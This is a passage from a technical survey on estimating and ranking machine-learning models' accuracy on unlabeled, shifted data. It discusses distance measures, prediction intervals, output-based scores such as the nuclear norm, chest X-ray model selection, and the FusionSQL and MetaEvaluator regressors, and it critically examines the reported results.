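Even the best correlation, 0.716, leaves about half the variation in the drops unexplained. One reason is that Kashyap and colleagues pooled the results of all the classifiers. The classifier trained on CoNLL, a set of news stories, scored 0.90 on its own test data but only 0.37 on WNUT, a set of tweets with rare names. The WNUT classifier scored 0.50 on its own test data and 0.66 on CoNLL. A symmetric distance such as MMD is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why the score fell 53 points in one direction and rose 16 in the other. Elsahar and Gallé's separate lines avoid at least part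 of this problem.

The tagging results also probably contain a copying error, since the scores of the classifiers trained on blogs and on Yahoo answers are practically identical on all eight test sets. Kashyap and colleagues found that texts were mostly no closer to their own dataset than to the nearest other one. The datasets overlap so much that calling each of them a domain is questionable. These results are also only correlations, and nobody used them to predict the drop on a domain left out of the fitting.

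### Ten domains are ten data points

The sentiment experiment has 506 pairs but only 22 other domains for any one network, and the smaller number limits how precise a prediction can be.

Suppose a company has ten labeled domains and fits a line to the classifier's accuracy drops. The usual 95% prediction interval for the drop on an eleventh domain at distance $d$ is

$$\hat{y} \pm t_{n-2}\, s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(d-\bar{d})^2}{\sum_j(d_j-\bar{d})^2}},$$

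where $n$ is the number of domains, $s$ measures how far they scatter around the line, and $t_{n-2}$ is a multiplier that grows when $n$ is small. The 1 under the square root stands for the new domain's own departure from the line, and more data cannot remove it.

The next table gives the half-width of the interval, in points, for a drop measured on a test set of the same size. The values are for a classifier that is about 90% accurate, a new domain at the average distance, and true drops that scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 3 points.

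| Labeled domains | 100 examples each | 1,000 examples each | 100,000 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62.2 | 46.2 | 44.0 |
| 5 | 14.8 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| 40 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 6.2 |

With ten domains, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples in each would take 990,000 more labels and narrow the interval by only 0.3 points on each side. Going from five domains to ten would narrow it far more. A company that pooled its 10,000 examples and treated them as independent would get an interval of about ±0.6 points, but that interval is for the average of the ten domains and is almost useless for predicting the result on an eleventh.

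Elsahar and Gallé found that the average error became acceptable with only three labeled domains. But a line fitted to three points gives a user almost no idea of how wrong a particular prediction could be.

### Building the interval from past errors

*Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha, 2026), a paper from Meta, builds such intervals without a regression line. It studies proxies, which are measurements that stand in for something harder to observe. For example, a classifier's scores can stand in for human judgments when estimating what share of a website's comments are toxic. The paper does not estimate accuracy, but its method also works for that if the regressor's prediction is used as the proxy.

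Let $b_k = \hat{a}_k - a_k$ be the error of the prediction in past domain $k$. The method treats each domain's underlying error as a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\rho$ and variance $\gamma^2$. It estimates $\rho$ by the average error $\bar{b}$, and $\gamma^2$ by the variance of the errors minus the part that sampling noise would produce anyway:

$$\hat{\gamma}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(b_k-\bar{b})^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\tilde{\sigma}_k^2.$$

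If the result is negative, the method sets it to zero. The 95% interval for the new domain is

$$\hat{a}_{\text{new}} - \bar{b} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 + \hat{\gamma}^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{new}}^2$ is the sampling variance of the new prediction.

Suppose a regressor's predictions for ten past domains were 2 points too high on average, and the errors had a variance of 10, of which sampling noise accounts for 1. Then $\hat{\gamma}^2$ is 9. If the regressor predicts 85% for a new domain with a sampling variance of 0.1, the interval is 83 ± 5.9, or about 77% to 89%. Without the adjustment, it would be 85 ± 0.6. The past errors have to come from domains the regressor was not fitted on, or they will be too small. Labeling roughly 150 random examples from the new domain would give an equally narrow interval.

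With few past domains, $\bar{b}$ and $\hat{\gamma}^2$ are uncertain, so Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues resample the domains, not the examples, many times with replacement. They recompute both numbers each time and take the interval from the spread of the predictions. In simulations with five domains, the simple formula's intervals sometimes contained the true value too rarely, and resampling reduced the problem. In the same simulations, larger samples made some unadjusted intervals worse, because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate.

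Their test on real text used CivilComments, with 25 publications as the domains. They left out one publication at a time and compared the proxy's interval for the share of toxic comments with the interval from human labels. The two overlapped for 64% of publications without the adjustment and for 96% with it. Overlap is a lenient criterion, since two intervals can overlap even when one misses the true share. The adjustment also widened the proxy's intervals from 0.5 to 1.3 times the width of those from the labels.

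All of this requires the domains to be exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the labels, nobody should have a reason to expect a larger or smaller error in the new domain than in the old ones. Kashyap and colleagues' sentiment results show how easily this fails. Their classifier trained on reviews of baby products lost 4.75 points on clothing, 7.75 on books and 4.75 on cameras. A 95% prediction interval based on these three drops, ignoring distance, runs from −2.9 to 14.4 points. But the classifier lost 18.75 points on movie reviews, which are a different kind of text from the shopping-site reviews behind the interval.

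A regressor relaxes the requirement somewhat, because the domains can be at different distances as long as their errors around the line are exchangeable. Gradual change over time can also break exchangeability, in which case Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent or similar domains. They acknowledge that no adjustment can correct for a drastic change unlike anything in the past.

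Splitting a large dataset doesn't create more domains either. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes domains from segments. Domains arise from different processes, such as another time, country or intervention, while segments are groups within one domain. Ten price ranges from the same shop are segments. Similar errors across these segments are not evidence that errors will be small in another shop.

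### Predicting how well a language model summarizes

In *DA-Pred*, Afzal, Matthes and Fabbri (2025) applied regression on domains to a large language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The task was summarization, so they predicted the change in a combined quality score instead of accuracy. Their 14 datasets included medical articles, patents, news and conversations. For each pair of datasets, the regressor's inputs included the average cosine similarity between text embeddings, the vocabulary overlap, and the model's quality scores on the source dataset.

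Afzal and colleagues' preferred regressor, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, had an $R^2$ of 0.92 in cross-validation, but this is probably too high. The 392 samples come from only 14 datasets, and they do not mention keeping all samples from one dataset together when they split the data. If they split at random, the regressor had been trained on samples from most of the datasets it was tested on. The regressor also predicts the change in score, which is the source score minus the target score, and the source score is one of its inputs. If the two scores were unrelated and equally variable, the source score alone would explain half the variation in the change.

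The four inputs that feature selection picked most often were the source summaries' coherence, consistency, relevance and factual accuracy. Embedding similarity was not among them, so the high $R^2$ is weak evidence that embedding distances are useful predictors.

Afzal and colleagues also tried four new datasets and compared the predictions with human ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. The predicted changes were 0.02, 0.07, −0.23 and −0.86, and the human ratings were 0.10, 0, −0.30 and −0.90. This result is more convincing because the datasets were new and the regressor correctly identified the one with by far the largest change. But it is based on four domains and 25 rated samples, and the raters' scores correlated with each other at only 0.4.

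## Can a distance rank different architectures on the same target?

Afzal and colleagues studied one language model on many datasets. A hospital choosing between several X-ray classifiers instead has one target, its own patients, and wants to know which model will be most accurate on them. Distances are badly suited to this, whether they come from one shared network or from each model's own features.

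### The same distance for every model, or a different scale for each

If one shared network, such as Inception, is used to compute the distance between source and target images, that distance does not depend on the classifier under test. Candidates trained on the same source therefore all get the same distance, so it cannot rank them. Fitting a separate regression line for each model only partly helps. Suppose the predicted accuracy at distance $d$ is $92 - 3d$ for one model and $90 - 2d$ for another. The first model has the higher predicted accuracy at distances below 2 and the second at distances above 2, but the difference between the lines comes entirely from the models' accuracies on the labeled shifts used for fitting.

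Distances measured in each model's own features can differ between models for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Multiplying a network's features by $c$ and dividing its last-layer weights by $c$ leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies the squared Fréchet distance by $c^2$. If Model A has a squared distance of 4 and Model B has 9, A looks better. Doubling A's features and halving its last-layer weights raises its squared distance to 16, so B now looks better.

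Dividing each distance by the total variance of the source features would cancel $c$, but not a change in the scale of a single feature. In the earlier two-feature example, the total variance is 6, and moving the first feature by 2 gives a normalized distance of 4/6, or 0.67. Multiplying the second feature, which the classifier ignores, by 10 raises the total variance to 105 and lowers the normalized distance to 0.04.

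Architectures also differ in how many features they have. A ResNet-18 has 512 and a ResNet-50 has 2,048. For 10,000 target images and independent features of variance 1, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a sampling bias of about 7 for the ResNet-18 and 105 for the ResNet-50 when there is no shift.

Feature scale has little effect on proxy A-distance, because the discriminator's boundary can be rescaled along with the features. Standardizing the features first removes most of the remaining effect of the discriminator's training settings.

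Proxy A-distance still doesn't separate differences that a network can represent from those that harm its predictions. Suppose two networks are both 97.7% accurate on the source. The first has a feature that records the background, but its last layer ignores that feature. The target's backgrounds move the feature by four standard deviations, which gives a proxy A-distance of 1.91, while accuracy stays at 97.7%. The second network has no background feature, but the target shifts by 2 the feature it uses to tell the classes apart, as in the earlier example. Its distance is only 0.68 and its accuracy falls to 75.0%, so choosing the network with the smaller distance would mean choosing the less accurate one.

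A network that maps every image to the same feature vector gets a perfect score, because its Fréchet distance, MMD and proxy A-distance are all zero, but its accuracy is no better than guessing.

### Strong within one network, weak across twelve

Guillory and colleagues' scatter plots show something like this in real networks. They plotted each measure against the true accuracy drop for all 12 of their ImageNet networks together, over corruptions, natural shifts and ImageNet-A. The Fréchet distance and MMD were almost uncorrelated with the drop in these pooled plots, but both correlations were much stronger for ResNet-18 alone. The discriminator-based measures tracked the drop better in the pooled plots, at least on natural shifts.

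Differences in feature scale would produce this pattern, because they affect the Fréchet distance and MMD but not an ideal discriminator. This explanation is an inference, since Guillory and colleagues did not rescale the features to test it, and the networks also differ in number of features and in how much accuracy they lose under the same shift. One could test it by dividing each network's distances by their average over the fitting shifts and pooling the plots again.

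Even a strong pooled correlation would not show that a measure can rank models. In the invented table in the first section, the predicted accuracies rank the three models in the reverse of their true order on every target, but the correlation between predicted and true accuracy over all twelve cells is 0.96, because most of the variation is between targets.

### Which measures explain accuracy across thousands of networks?

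A proper test has to hold the target fixed and vary the network. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, did this with about 12,000 networks. They used three collections of related datasets: digits rotated by different angles (RotatedMNIST), photographs from four sources (VLCS), and a mix of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches (PACS). For each choice of training data, they trained networks with 100 random settings of batch size, learning rate and similar options. They computed each measure on half the target images and the true error on the other half.

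The table gives the rank correlation with target error, averaged over the targets. In the last two columns, a regression combines the measure with source error.

| Measure | Alone | With source error, one formula for all targets | With source error, a formula for each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.712 | – | – |
| Entropy of the target predictions | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 |
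| Divergence from the 2010 bound | 0.154 | 0.336 | 0.772 |
| Divergence from the 2006 bound | 0.151 | 0.360 | 0.753 |
| Difference of means and covariances | 0.100 | 0.733 | 0.808 |

On their own, the distances rank the networks far worse than source error does, even though source error uses no target data. The difference of means and covariances, the measure in the table most similar to the Fréchet distance, does worst. Ben-David and colleagues' 2006 bound adds the divergence to the source error. When Vedantam and colleagues ranked the networks by that sum, the correlation was 0.027, probably because the divergence varies so much between networks that it outweighs the source error.

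The distances look better in the last column, and Vedantam and colleagues name MMD among the good predictors in their abstract. But fitting a separate formula for each target requires the true errors of other networks on that target, and therefore target labels. With a single formula for all targets, adding MMD to source error made the ranking worse than using source error alone. So MMD contains extra information about which networks will do well, but a user without target labels doesn't know how to weight it.

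Vedantam and colleagues also checked whether the theory's assumptions had failed and found that they mostly held. The term $\lambda$ was small, so a single classifier using the networks' features could do well on both source and target. The bounds were loose because the features made it easy to tell source from target, and many networks still classified the target well.

Entropy, which is low when a network is confident, beat source error only because of the digits, where its correlation was 0.853 and source error's was 0.744. Source error had the higher correlation on VLCS (0.625 against 0.557) and on PACS (0.732 against 0.662).

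Every network for a given target had the same architecture, so the experiment doesn't test whether a distance can rank, say, a ResNet against a vision transformer. Ranking networks of the same design should have been easier, since all the networks being compared had the same number of features.

### When source accuracy gives the right order

Two models keep their source order on the target unless the better one loses so much more accuracy than the other that its lead disappears. If A is 90% accurate on the source and B is 85%, A stays ahead as long as it loses less than 5 points more than B. Source accuracy should therefore rank models well when they differ a lot in quality and the shift affects them similarly. It is less reliable when the models are closely matched, or when only some of them had training that protects against the shift, as AugMix does against corruptions.

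Ranking models by their source scores can also fail completely. In *Ranking Models in Unlabeled New Environments*, Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021) ranked 280 models for person re-identification, the task of finding images of the same person taken by other cameras. They used mean average precision, which is high when the correct matches come near the top of the results. Across five pairs of source and target datasets, the rank correlation between source and target scores ranged from −0.173 to 0.335. In one case, the model with the best source score was 5.5 points below the best model on the target.

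Sun and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted because they were trained from scratch on fairly small datasets. The choice of models may have contributed, because the 280 models are 28 methods, each saved at ten points during training, and a later checkpoint can fit the source better without improving on the target. The correlations therefore rest on far fewer than 280 independent models.

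### Ranking the models on a stand-in dataset

Distances computed in one shared network can rank datasets, though not models. Sun and colleagues use these distances to build a labeled stand-in for the target, then rank the models by their measured scores on it. This method needs no regressor, and the scale of each model's own features doesn't matter because all the distances come from an Inception network trained on ImageNet.

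They start with a pool of labeled images from eight other datasets, some real and some computer-generated. They average the features of each person's images, group the people into 20 clusters, and compare each cluster with the target in two ways: by the Fréchet distance, $\text{FID}_k$, and by the absolute difference in feature variance, $V_k$. The weight of cluster $k$ is

$$w_k = \lambda\,\text{softmax}(-\text{FID})_k + (1-\lambda)\,\text{softmax}(-V)_k,$$

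where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and $\lambda$, unrelated to the term in the bound, sets the balance between the two comparisons. Clusters that resemble the target get more weight. Finally, they draw 500 people at random according to these weights, and the images of those people form the stand-in. The search takes about 400 seconds.

The table compares the resulting rank correlations with those from the source, from a random mixture of the other datasets, and from the computer-generated dataset UnrealPerson.

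| Source → target | Source | Random mixture | UnrealPerson | Searched stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 → DukeMTMC | 0.320 | 0.725 | 0.837 | 0.858 |
| MSMT17 → Market-1501 | 0.335 | 0.643 | 0.854 | 0.884 |
| Market-1501 → DukeMTMC | −0.119 | 0.713 | 0.933 | 0.939 |
| Market-1501 → MSMT17 | −0.173 | 0.711 | 0.941 | 0.949 |
| DukeMTMC → Market-1501 | 0.314 | 0.642 | 0.837 | 0.866 |

This is the best result for a distance in model ranking, and it only requires the distance to find similar images, which distances do well. Replacing the Fréchet distance with MMD changed the correlation by less than 0.01 on the one pair tested. But most of the improvement over source accuracy comes from testing the models on any large dataset they were not trained on. Always using UnrealPerson, with no search, would have lowered the correlation by at most 0.03.

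The search made more difference to the final choice of model. For the first pair in the table, the model chosen using the stand-in scored 38.10, close to the best possible 38.12, while the one chosen using UnrealPerson scored 37.16. However, Sun and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.6 because it worked best on this same pair when judged against the true ranking, so this result is slightly optimistic and the other pairs are a better test.

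Re-identification suits this method unusually well because the people in the stand-in can differ from those in the target. In ordinary classification, the stand-in needs the same classes as the source and target, and few such datasets exist. A hospital, for example, would need labeled X-rays from several other hospitals, covering the same diagnoses. Sun and colleagues tried the method with 70 classifiers on DomainNet, training on clip art and using each of the other five collections as the target. The searched stand-in came first on four targets and second on one, but it had no clear lead over the best single dataset. With only four very different collections to draw from, the search mostly picked images from one of them.

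### Ranking models by their predictions

More recent comparisons mostly leave out feature distances. In 2025, Deng and colleagues, whose results for ATC and average energy appear in the first section, tested 12 scores, all computed from the models' outputs. Their candidates included 180 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet and 90 vision-language models, such as CLIP, that classify images using a text description of each class, without training on the task. They used 65 networks for CIFAR-10, 45 for Camelyon17 (tissue images) and 66 for iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras).

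The score that did best overall is the nuclear norm, which is high when a model is confident and spreads its predictions over many classes. To compute it, one puts the class probabilities for $n$ images and $k$ classes into a matrix $P$ with one row per image. The score is

$$\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}},$$

where $\|P\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much of it lies along each of several independent directions. Take four images and two classes. If a model assigns two images to each class with complete certainty, the score is 1. If it assigns all four to the same class with complete certainty, the rows are identical and the score is 0.71. If it gives both classes a probability of 0.5 every time, the score is 0.5.

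The table shows average rank correlations with accuracy. The last column covers Camelyon17, iWildCam and DomainNet, and uses the F1-score instead of accuracy where the classes are very uneven.

| Score | Six ImageNet targets | Four CIFAR-10 targets | Camelyon17, iWildCam and DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average energy | 0.290 | 0.442 | 0.398 |
| Average confidence | 0.809 | 0.592 | 0.567 |
| DoC | 0.935 | 0.753 | 0.547 |
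| ATC | 0.942 | 0.788 | 0.551 |
| COT | 0.879 | 0.850 | 0.814 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.856 |

ATC and DoC do extremely well on mild shifts. On ImageNet-V2, ATC's correlation was nearly perfect, while the nuclear norm's was 0.939. This may be mostly because the formulas for ATC and DoC both include source accuracy. The comparison doesn't include source accuracy by itself, so it doesn't show whether any of the scores does better than source accuracy alone. It also doesn't include a feature distance.

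The nuclear norm outperforms ATC and DoC when the shift is harder. On Camelyon17, its correlation was 0.772, compared with 0.111 for ATC and 0.046 for DoC. The latter two correlations are indistinguishable from zero with 45 networks, some of which differ only in their random seed. The CIFAR-10 averages also call for some caution because several scores have identical correlations on two supposedly separate re-collected test sets, which looks like a copying error.

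Scores based on outputs also depend on the outputs' scale. Doubling all of a network's outputs leaves its predicted classes unchanged but makes it more confident. In a two-class problem where the outputs differ by 1, doubling them raises the confidence from 73% to 88%. Average confidence and the nuclear norm would both rise, but accuracy would not change. ATC avoids this in two-class problems because its threshold moves with the confidences. Average energy is also sensitive to adding a constant to all the outputs, which doesn't change the probabilities. That may be why it compares networks so poorly but can track one network's accuracy across corruptions very well.

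The nuclear norm is also higher for varied predictions when the target isn't varied. Suppose all four images in the example belong to the same class. A model that classifies them all correctly with complete certainty scores 0.71, while an equally confident model that gets two of them wrong scores 1. In Deng and colleagues' results, the nuclear norm still had a correlation of 0.876 on iWildCam, where some species are much more common than others, so moderate imbalance doesn't necessarily make it unreliable.

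Researchers already use the nuclear norm to choose between versions of a model. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) picked its settings this way on VLCS and on TerraIncognita, another set of animal photographs. It reports higher accuracy than rival methods whose settings were chosen with target labels. The higher accuracy mostly reflects how well its adaptation method works, so it is weak evidence of how close the chosen version came to the best one.

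### Six chest X-ray models

*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) studies the hospital's problem. It ranks six pre-trained models, five medical ones and the general-purpose CLIP, by how well they detect pneumonia in PadChest, a collection none of them had seen. The labeled source was one of three other X-ray collections. The true ranking is by AUC, not accuracy, so it doesn't measure whether a model's cut-off still suits the new data.

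Their score, pseudo-label discrepancy, tests whether a model sorts the target images into groups that really differ. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the target X-rays by the model's predicted probability of pneumonia and divide them into, for example, ten equal groups.
2. Label every X-ray in one group "healthy", add the same number of true pneumonia cases from the source, and train a small classifier to separate them. Measure its AUC on held-out source data.
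3. Label the same group "pneumonia", add healthy source cases instead, and train and test another small classifier.
4. Subtract the second AUC from the first.

If the group is almost all healthy, the labels in step 2 are right and those in step 3 are wrong, so the difference is large. If the group is mixed, both sets of labels are about equally wrong and the difference is near zero. A good model produces groups with large differences in either direction. To get one score per model, Larrea and colleagues average the sizes of these differences, starting with the groups the model is most certain about and adding the others step by step.

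They tested the models with a small classifier trained on source labels and also zero-shot, using only text prompts. The table gives rank correlations with the true order for ten groups.

| Source | Held-out source images | Trained: source AUC | Trained: discrepancy | Zero-shot: source AUC | Zero-shot: discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 7,506 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.714 |
| NIH | 954 | 0.829 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.886 |
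| CheXpert | 113 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.886 | 0.943 |

Source AUC is better in three of the six comparisons, worse in two and tied in one. With six models, a correlation of 0.943 differs from 1.000 by a single swap of neighbors in the ranking, which is far too little to choose between methods. A random order would score at least 0.943 less than 1% of the time, so the score clearly contains some information, but part of that comes from ranking CLIP last, which is easy. For the five medical models alone, one swap gives a correlation of 0.90, which a random order would match or beat about 4% of the time. All three rows also use the same six models and the same target.

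Larrea and colleagues argue that their score is most useful when labeled data are scarce. When they reduced the held-out NIH images to 100, its correlation averaged 0.911, compared with 0.749 for source AUC. With 50 MIMIC-CXR images, the figures were 0.683 and 0.605. It makes sense that source AUC does worse with so few images, since 50 can't separate closely matched models. But the classifiers still trained on the full training set, which for MIMIC-CXR is about 30,000 labeled X-rays, and anyone with that many could hold out more than 50. CheXpert, with 563 labeled images in total, is a more realistic case, and the two methods tied there for trained classifiers. The experiment also matched the target's share of pneumonia cases to the source's, which a hospital without labels could not do.

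A hospital that can label even a few dozen X-rays can compare two models better by labeling ones on which they disagree than by using any of these scores. When both models choose between the same two diagnoses, exactly one is right wherever they disagree, so only those X-rays affect which model is more accurate. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of the target and Model A is right on 70% of those cases, which makes it 4 points more accurate overall. If a radiologist labels 50 of the X-rays on which they disagree, A will be right on most of them more than 99% of the time. Among 50 X-rays picked at random, the models would disagree on only about five.

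## Can one regressor judge a model it has never seen?

Deng and Zheng's method needs a separate regressor for each model, so a hospital comparing the six chest X-ray models would need six. The same distance may correspond to 90% accuracy for one network and 60% for another, partly because feature scale differs between architectures, so a line fitted to one network's results does not apply to another. A regressor that takes the mean feature vector as input also cannot be used on a network with a different number of features.

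Refitting is slow mainly because each new model must process every sample set, which meant 30 million images per classifier in Deng and Zheng's digit experiments. Large language models take much longer per answer, but researchers often refit for them too. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting which questions a language model will get right, trains its predictors on each model's own scores.

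### Starting from a regressor fitted on 20 models

Text-to-SQL models turn a question in ordinary language into a database query. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models*, introduced FusionSQL, which predicts what share of these queries will return the correct result. It describes the shift between a model's training data and the target with three kinds of distance, all computed from the model's features:

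- The Fréchet term compares the mean and variance of each feature but ignores how the features vary together.
- The Mahalanobis term measures how far each target vector is from the source mean, after dividing every feature by its standard deviation in the source. FusionSQL keeps the mean and the standard deviation of these distances, so a few very unusual questions can affect the description.
- The sliced Wasserstein term compares the whole distributions along 24 to 34 lines. Some of the lines are random, and the others follow the directions in which the data vary most.

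This description has the same length for every model, so one regressor can take any model's description as input. It also avoids the unstable matrix inverse that the full Mahalanobis distance requires.

Pham and colleagues fitted a small neural network on these descriptions. Over five pairs of source and target datasets, its MAE averaged 3.9 points for five models whose results had gone into the fitting. For new models they used Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm, which looks for starting weights that need only a little adjustment for each model. It begins with weights $\theta$, adjusts them on one model's labeled results to get $\theta_m$, and moves the starting weights a little in that direction:

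$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\theta_m - \theta).$$

After doing this repeatedly with 20 models, they tested the regressor on five others. Its mean absolute error averaged 6.2 points, compared with 10.7 for the better of two methods in which GPT-5 judged the queries.

However, all five test models had close relatives among the 20 used to train the regressor. These included two smaller versions of CodeLlama-34B and StarCoder2-15B, and a larger version of Phi-3-mini. The result therefore applies to new members of familiar model families and is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar designs.

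### MetaEvaluator: one shared network and a small vector for each model

The same group presented MetaEvaluator at KDD 2026, a data-mining conference. It extends the approach to image classifiers and changes how the regressor adapts. Instead of adjusting all its weights for a new model, MetaEvaluator adjusts only a vector of 512 numbers, called the context vector. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a pool of reference models on their source datasets, then freeze them.
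2. Draw labeled sample sets from a large synthetic collection. The team made 30,000 sets of 10,000 examples. The text sets vary the database structure, the query operations and the wording, while the image sets vary the classes, backgrounds and styles.
3. Run the reference models on the sample sets. Record each model's true accuracy on each set, along with the Fréchet, Mahalanobis and sliced Wasserstein terms.
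4. Train the shared network and the context vectors in turn. One part of the sample sets serves to adjust each model's vector while the shared weights stay fixed. The other part serves to adjust the shared weights while the vectors stay fixed.
5. For a new model, create a new context vector and adjust it on labeled sample sets, leaving the shared weights alone. Then compute the description of the unlabeled target and feed it to the network together with the vector.

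The prediction is

$$\hat{a}_T = g_\theta(s_T, c_{\text{new}}),$$

where $s_T$ is the description of the target, $c_{\text{new}}$ is the context vector and $g_\theta$ is the shared network.

A much simpler regressor shows what the context vector does. Suppose it has learned the formula $\hat{a} = 92 - cd$ from the pool, where $d$ is a distance and $c$ is a single number for each model. A new model has accuracies of 87%, 80% and 74% on labeled sample sets at distances 2, 4 and 6. Least squares gives $c$ = 2.96, so the predicted accuracy on a target at distance 5 is 77.2%. If another network had the same accuracies but features ten times as large, its distances to the sample sets would be 20, 40 and 60, and $c$ would be 0.296. The same target would then be at distance 50, and the prediction would still be 77.2%.

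### The reported errors

The team tested MetaEvaluator on five image networks (ResNeXt-50, RegNetY-8GF, ConvNeXt-Tiny, ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Small) and five text-to-SQL models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. None of the ten was in the pool. The table gives the average MAE in accuracy points.

| Method | Images | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 17.49 | 17.72 |
| DoC | 16.55 | 15.86 |
| AutoEval (Deng and Zheng's method) | 11.80 | 12.02 |
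| Self-training ensembles | 11.30 as printed | – |
| NL2SQL-BUGS, an error detector | – | 9.61 |
| MetaEvaluator | 3.76 | 3.66 |

Another simple baseline, which averages the accuracies on similar labeled datasets, had an error of 9.74 points on images. MetaEvaluator also did fairly well on five models for which only text outputs were available, with an error of 4.71 points.

The average error reported for self-training ensembles is too high. The five individual errors are 10.02, 9.28, 10.11, 10.46 and 10.63, which average 10.10. MetaEvaluator's error is still far lower than this corrected average.

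MetaEvaluator's image tests used USPS, SVHN, Pascal and ImageNet, four of the five targets on which Deng and Zheng had tested their own regressors. They left out the fifth, Caltech, where distance had been so misleading. On the four shared targets, Deng and Zheng's neural regressor had an MAE of 1.7 points and their linear one 5.7. The networks and sample sets were different, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, a regressor fitted for one model can evidently do much better than the 11.80 reported for AutoEval, and sometimes better than MetaEvaluator.

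### Which part of the model to adjust

The team also compared MetaEvaluator with six standard meta-learning algorithms, using the same descriptions, network and sample sets for each.

| Algorithm | What it adjusts for a new model | MAE (points) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | Nothing | 12.45 | 0 |
| MAML | All weights | 11.63 | 12 |
| Reptile | All weights | 9.12 | 9 |
| First-order MAML | All weights | 8.88 | 10 |
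| ANIL | Last layer | 8.47 | 8 |
| Meta-SGD | All weights, with learned step sizes | 8.21 | 9 |
| MetaEvaluator | Context vector | 3.26 | 3 |

The large gap suggests that the context vector matters more than the distances do. Adjusting fewer numbers may reduce overfitting, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because ANIL also leaves most of the network unchanged and did hardly better than first-order MAML. It may also matter that the context vector enters the network alongside the distances, where it can change how the network uses them, for instance by correcting for a model's feature scale. ANIL, by contrast, can only recombine the outputs of the earlier layers.

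Some of the gap could also come from how well the team tuned the alternatives. Reptile had an error of 9.12 points here but 6.2 in the FusionSQL experiments, although those used different test models, none of which were image networks. The team also describes Meta-SGD and ANIL as approaching MAML's accuracy and Reptile as falling behind, but all three had smaller errors than MAML.

### What a new model costs

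MetaEvaluator needs no labels from the target, but it does need labeled sample sets for every new model, because choosing the context vector requires the model's accuracy on at least some data. The synthetic examples come with labels but must suit the new model's task. To adjust MetaEvaluator to a pneumonia classifier, a hospital would need synthetic X-rays with reliable diagnoses and, most likely, a pool of other X-ray classifiers.

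The team estimates that generating 3.4 million text examples and 2.5 million images cost $946. It reports that building the collection took about two hours and training the shared network took one hour. Each new model then takes one to two minutes, compared with several hours for methods that retrain.

Those minutes probably don't include running the new model on the sample sets. Each set has 10,000 examples, so a text-to-SQL model would have to write 83 queries a second to finish one in two minutes. That is implausible for a 70-billion-parameter model on the team's workstation, which had four consumer graphics cards. If running the model takes most of the time, MetaEvaluator saves a user much less time than the comparison suggests, unless it can adjust the vector using far fewer sample sets than a separate regressor needs.

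A user could also label part of the target dataset. For a model with about 75% accuracy, roughly 85 randomly chosen and correctly labeled examples would estimate accuracy with an average error of 3.76 points, the same as MetaEvaluator's on images. The same labels could be reused to test other models. MetaEvaluator is therefore most useful when nobody can label the target data, for example because of privacy rules.

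### How new were the models and the targets?

The team varied how many of the test architectures MetaEvaluator's pool covered. The MAE was 3.06 points when the pool covered at least three quarters of them and 7.47 when it covered less than a quarter. None of the test models was supposed to be in the pool, so "covered" presumably refers to the type of architecture and not to the trained model. The main results of 3.76 and 3.66 are closer to the high-coverage figure, so most of the test models were probably related to models in the pool, as in the FusionSQL tests. The 7.47 figure is therefore a better guide to the error on a new architecture.

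Reducing the variety of the synthetic data had a similar effect. The error rose from 3.06 to 5.23 points when the data covered at most half the range of shifts, and to 6.84 when they covered at most a quarter.

The full synthetic collection was close to the test targets. In the team's two-dimensional plots, its image data overlap every group of real datasets, including those that supplied the four targets. The text part appears to be FusionSQL's collection, since both have exactly 3,373,204 examples. Pham and colleagues added irrelevant phrases to its questions to imitate those in two existing benchmarks, including BIRD, which is also a test target. They generated its queries with OmniSQL, which also produced SynSQL-2.5M, another of FusionSQL's targets.

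Building the collection with the targets in mind makes the test easier than it would be with a target nobody had considered. It is still different from fitting on the test questions, and a developer may reasonably imitate the data that users are likely to have. The image results also rest on only four targets, all of them natural shifts used in this field since 2020. If the networks started from ImageNet weights, as fine-tuned image networks usually do, the ImageNet target was not new to them either.

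FusionSQL estimated the accuracy of new models on unlabeled targets before MetaEvaluator did, though the MetaEvaluator team calls its framework the first of its kind. MetaEvaluator's code is public, but as of October 2026 no other group appears to have published a replication.

### A small error can still reverse the order

Comparing models by a shared regressor's predicted accuracies can put them in the wrong order. Suppose Model A is 71% accurate on the target and Model B is 74%. If the regressor overestimates A by 3.76 points and underestimates B by the same amount, it predicts 74.8% for A and 70.2% for B. Errors of this size are typical for MetaEvaluator on images, and a user relying on these predictions would choose A, the less accurate model.

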